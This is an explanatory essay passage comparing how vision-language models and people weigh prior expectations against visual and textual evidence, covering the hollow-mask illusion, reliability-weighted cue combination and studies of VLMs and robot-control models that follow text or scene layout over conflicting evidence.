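Grounding can also differ between spatial relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed the picture for left and right but not for above and below. On front and back, it did worse than chance only when given the real picture. Those answers were visually grounded but inaccurate, since they depended on the image and came out reversed. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account allows for this, because a state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it.

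### People have priors too

An obvious reply to the sceptics is that human perception also depends on expectation. The idea that seeing is a kind of inference goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, and the Bayesian formula used for the cup example is a modern version of it. In the hollow-mask illusion, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face bulging outwards, even to people who know it is hollow, because they have seen many faces and none that curved inwards.

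*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews evidence that language affects human perception as well. Russian has separate words for two shades of blue, and Russian speakers are faster at telling those shades apart. The advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time, so it seems to depend on having the words available. Describing a face in words also makes it harder to recognise afterwards, although the size of the effect depends on when the description takes place.

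So a prior that influences a visual answer, or even one that comes from language, doesn't make perception ungrounded. What matters is how much weight the prior gets as the evidence improves. Psychologists measure this by making two sources disagree slightly. For two noisy estimates of one quantity, such as the width of a block judged by eye (s_V) and by touch (s_H), the best combined estimate is

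s = w s_V + (1 − w) s_H, with w = r_V / (r_V + r_H)

where r is the reliability of each source, meaning one divided by its variance. Suppose a block looks 55 millimetres wide and feels 50. If sight is four times as reliable as touch, w is 0.8 and the best estimate is 54 millimetres. If blur makes sight only as reliable as touch, the best estimate is 52.5. The human brain combines the senses by weighting them according to their reliability, and ignores one of them only when it infers that the two have different causes.

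Xie and Alanwar ran this kind of test on six VLMs, using an image and a text that disagreed. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, as people do, but their weighting changed only 11 to 82% as steeply as the ideal rule requires. Many answers copied the text. By this measure the models differ from an ideal observer only in degree, and the best of the six came fairly close.

The hollow-mask illusion weakens when the viewer comes close and looks with both eyes, because the evidence of depth becomes clearer. The evidence in the images of the altered animals is already very clear to a person, yet the five models from 2025 almost always gave the usual number of legs.

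But the models may have seen the fifth leg only faintly, in which case the usual number is a sensible answer. A fair test has to measure first how well the model reads the detail when it has no prior expectation, and then whether its answer changes at the point where that evidence should outweigh the prior. Fang and colleagues came close to this with their misleading captions, where small open models usually followed the evidence in the image when they could read it.

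People and models may differ more in how they treat a source of information that seems unnecessary. Xie and Alanwar trained robot-control models in scenes where the layout always identified the task, so the written instruction added nothing. When the instruction later conflicted with the layout, one model never followed it, although the same design followed instructions in 97% of trials where only the instruction identified the task. A model from another family followed the conflicting instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time. The brain's rule would still have weighted the instruction by its reliability.

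Xie and Alanwar added a tag identifying the task to every training image, but the model never learned to use it because the instructions already specified the task. Ahmed and colleagues predict the same failure for VLMs trained on questions with guessable answers.
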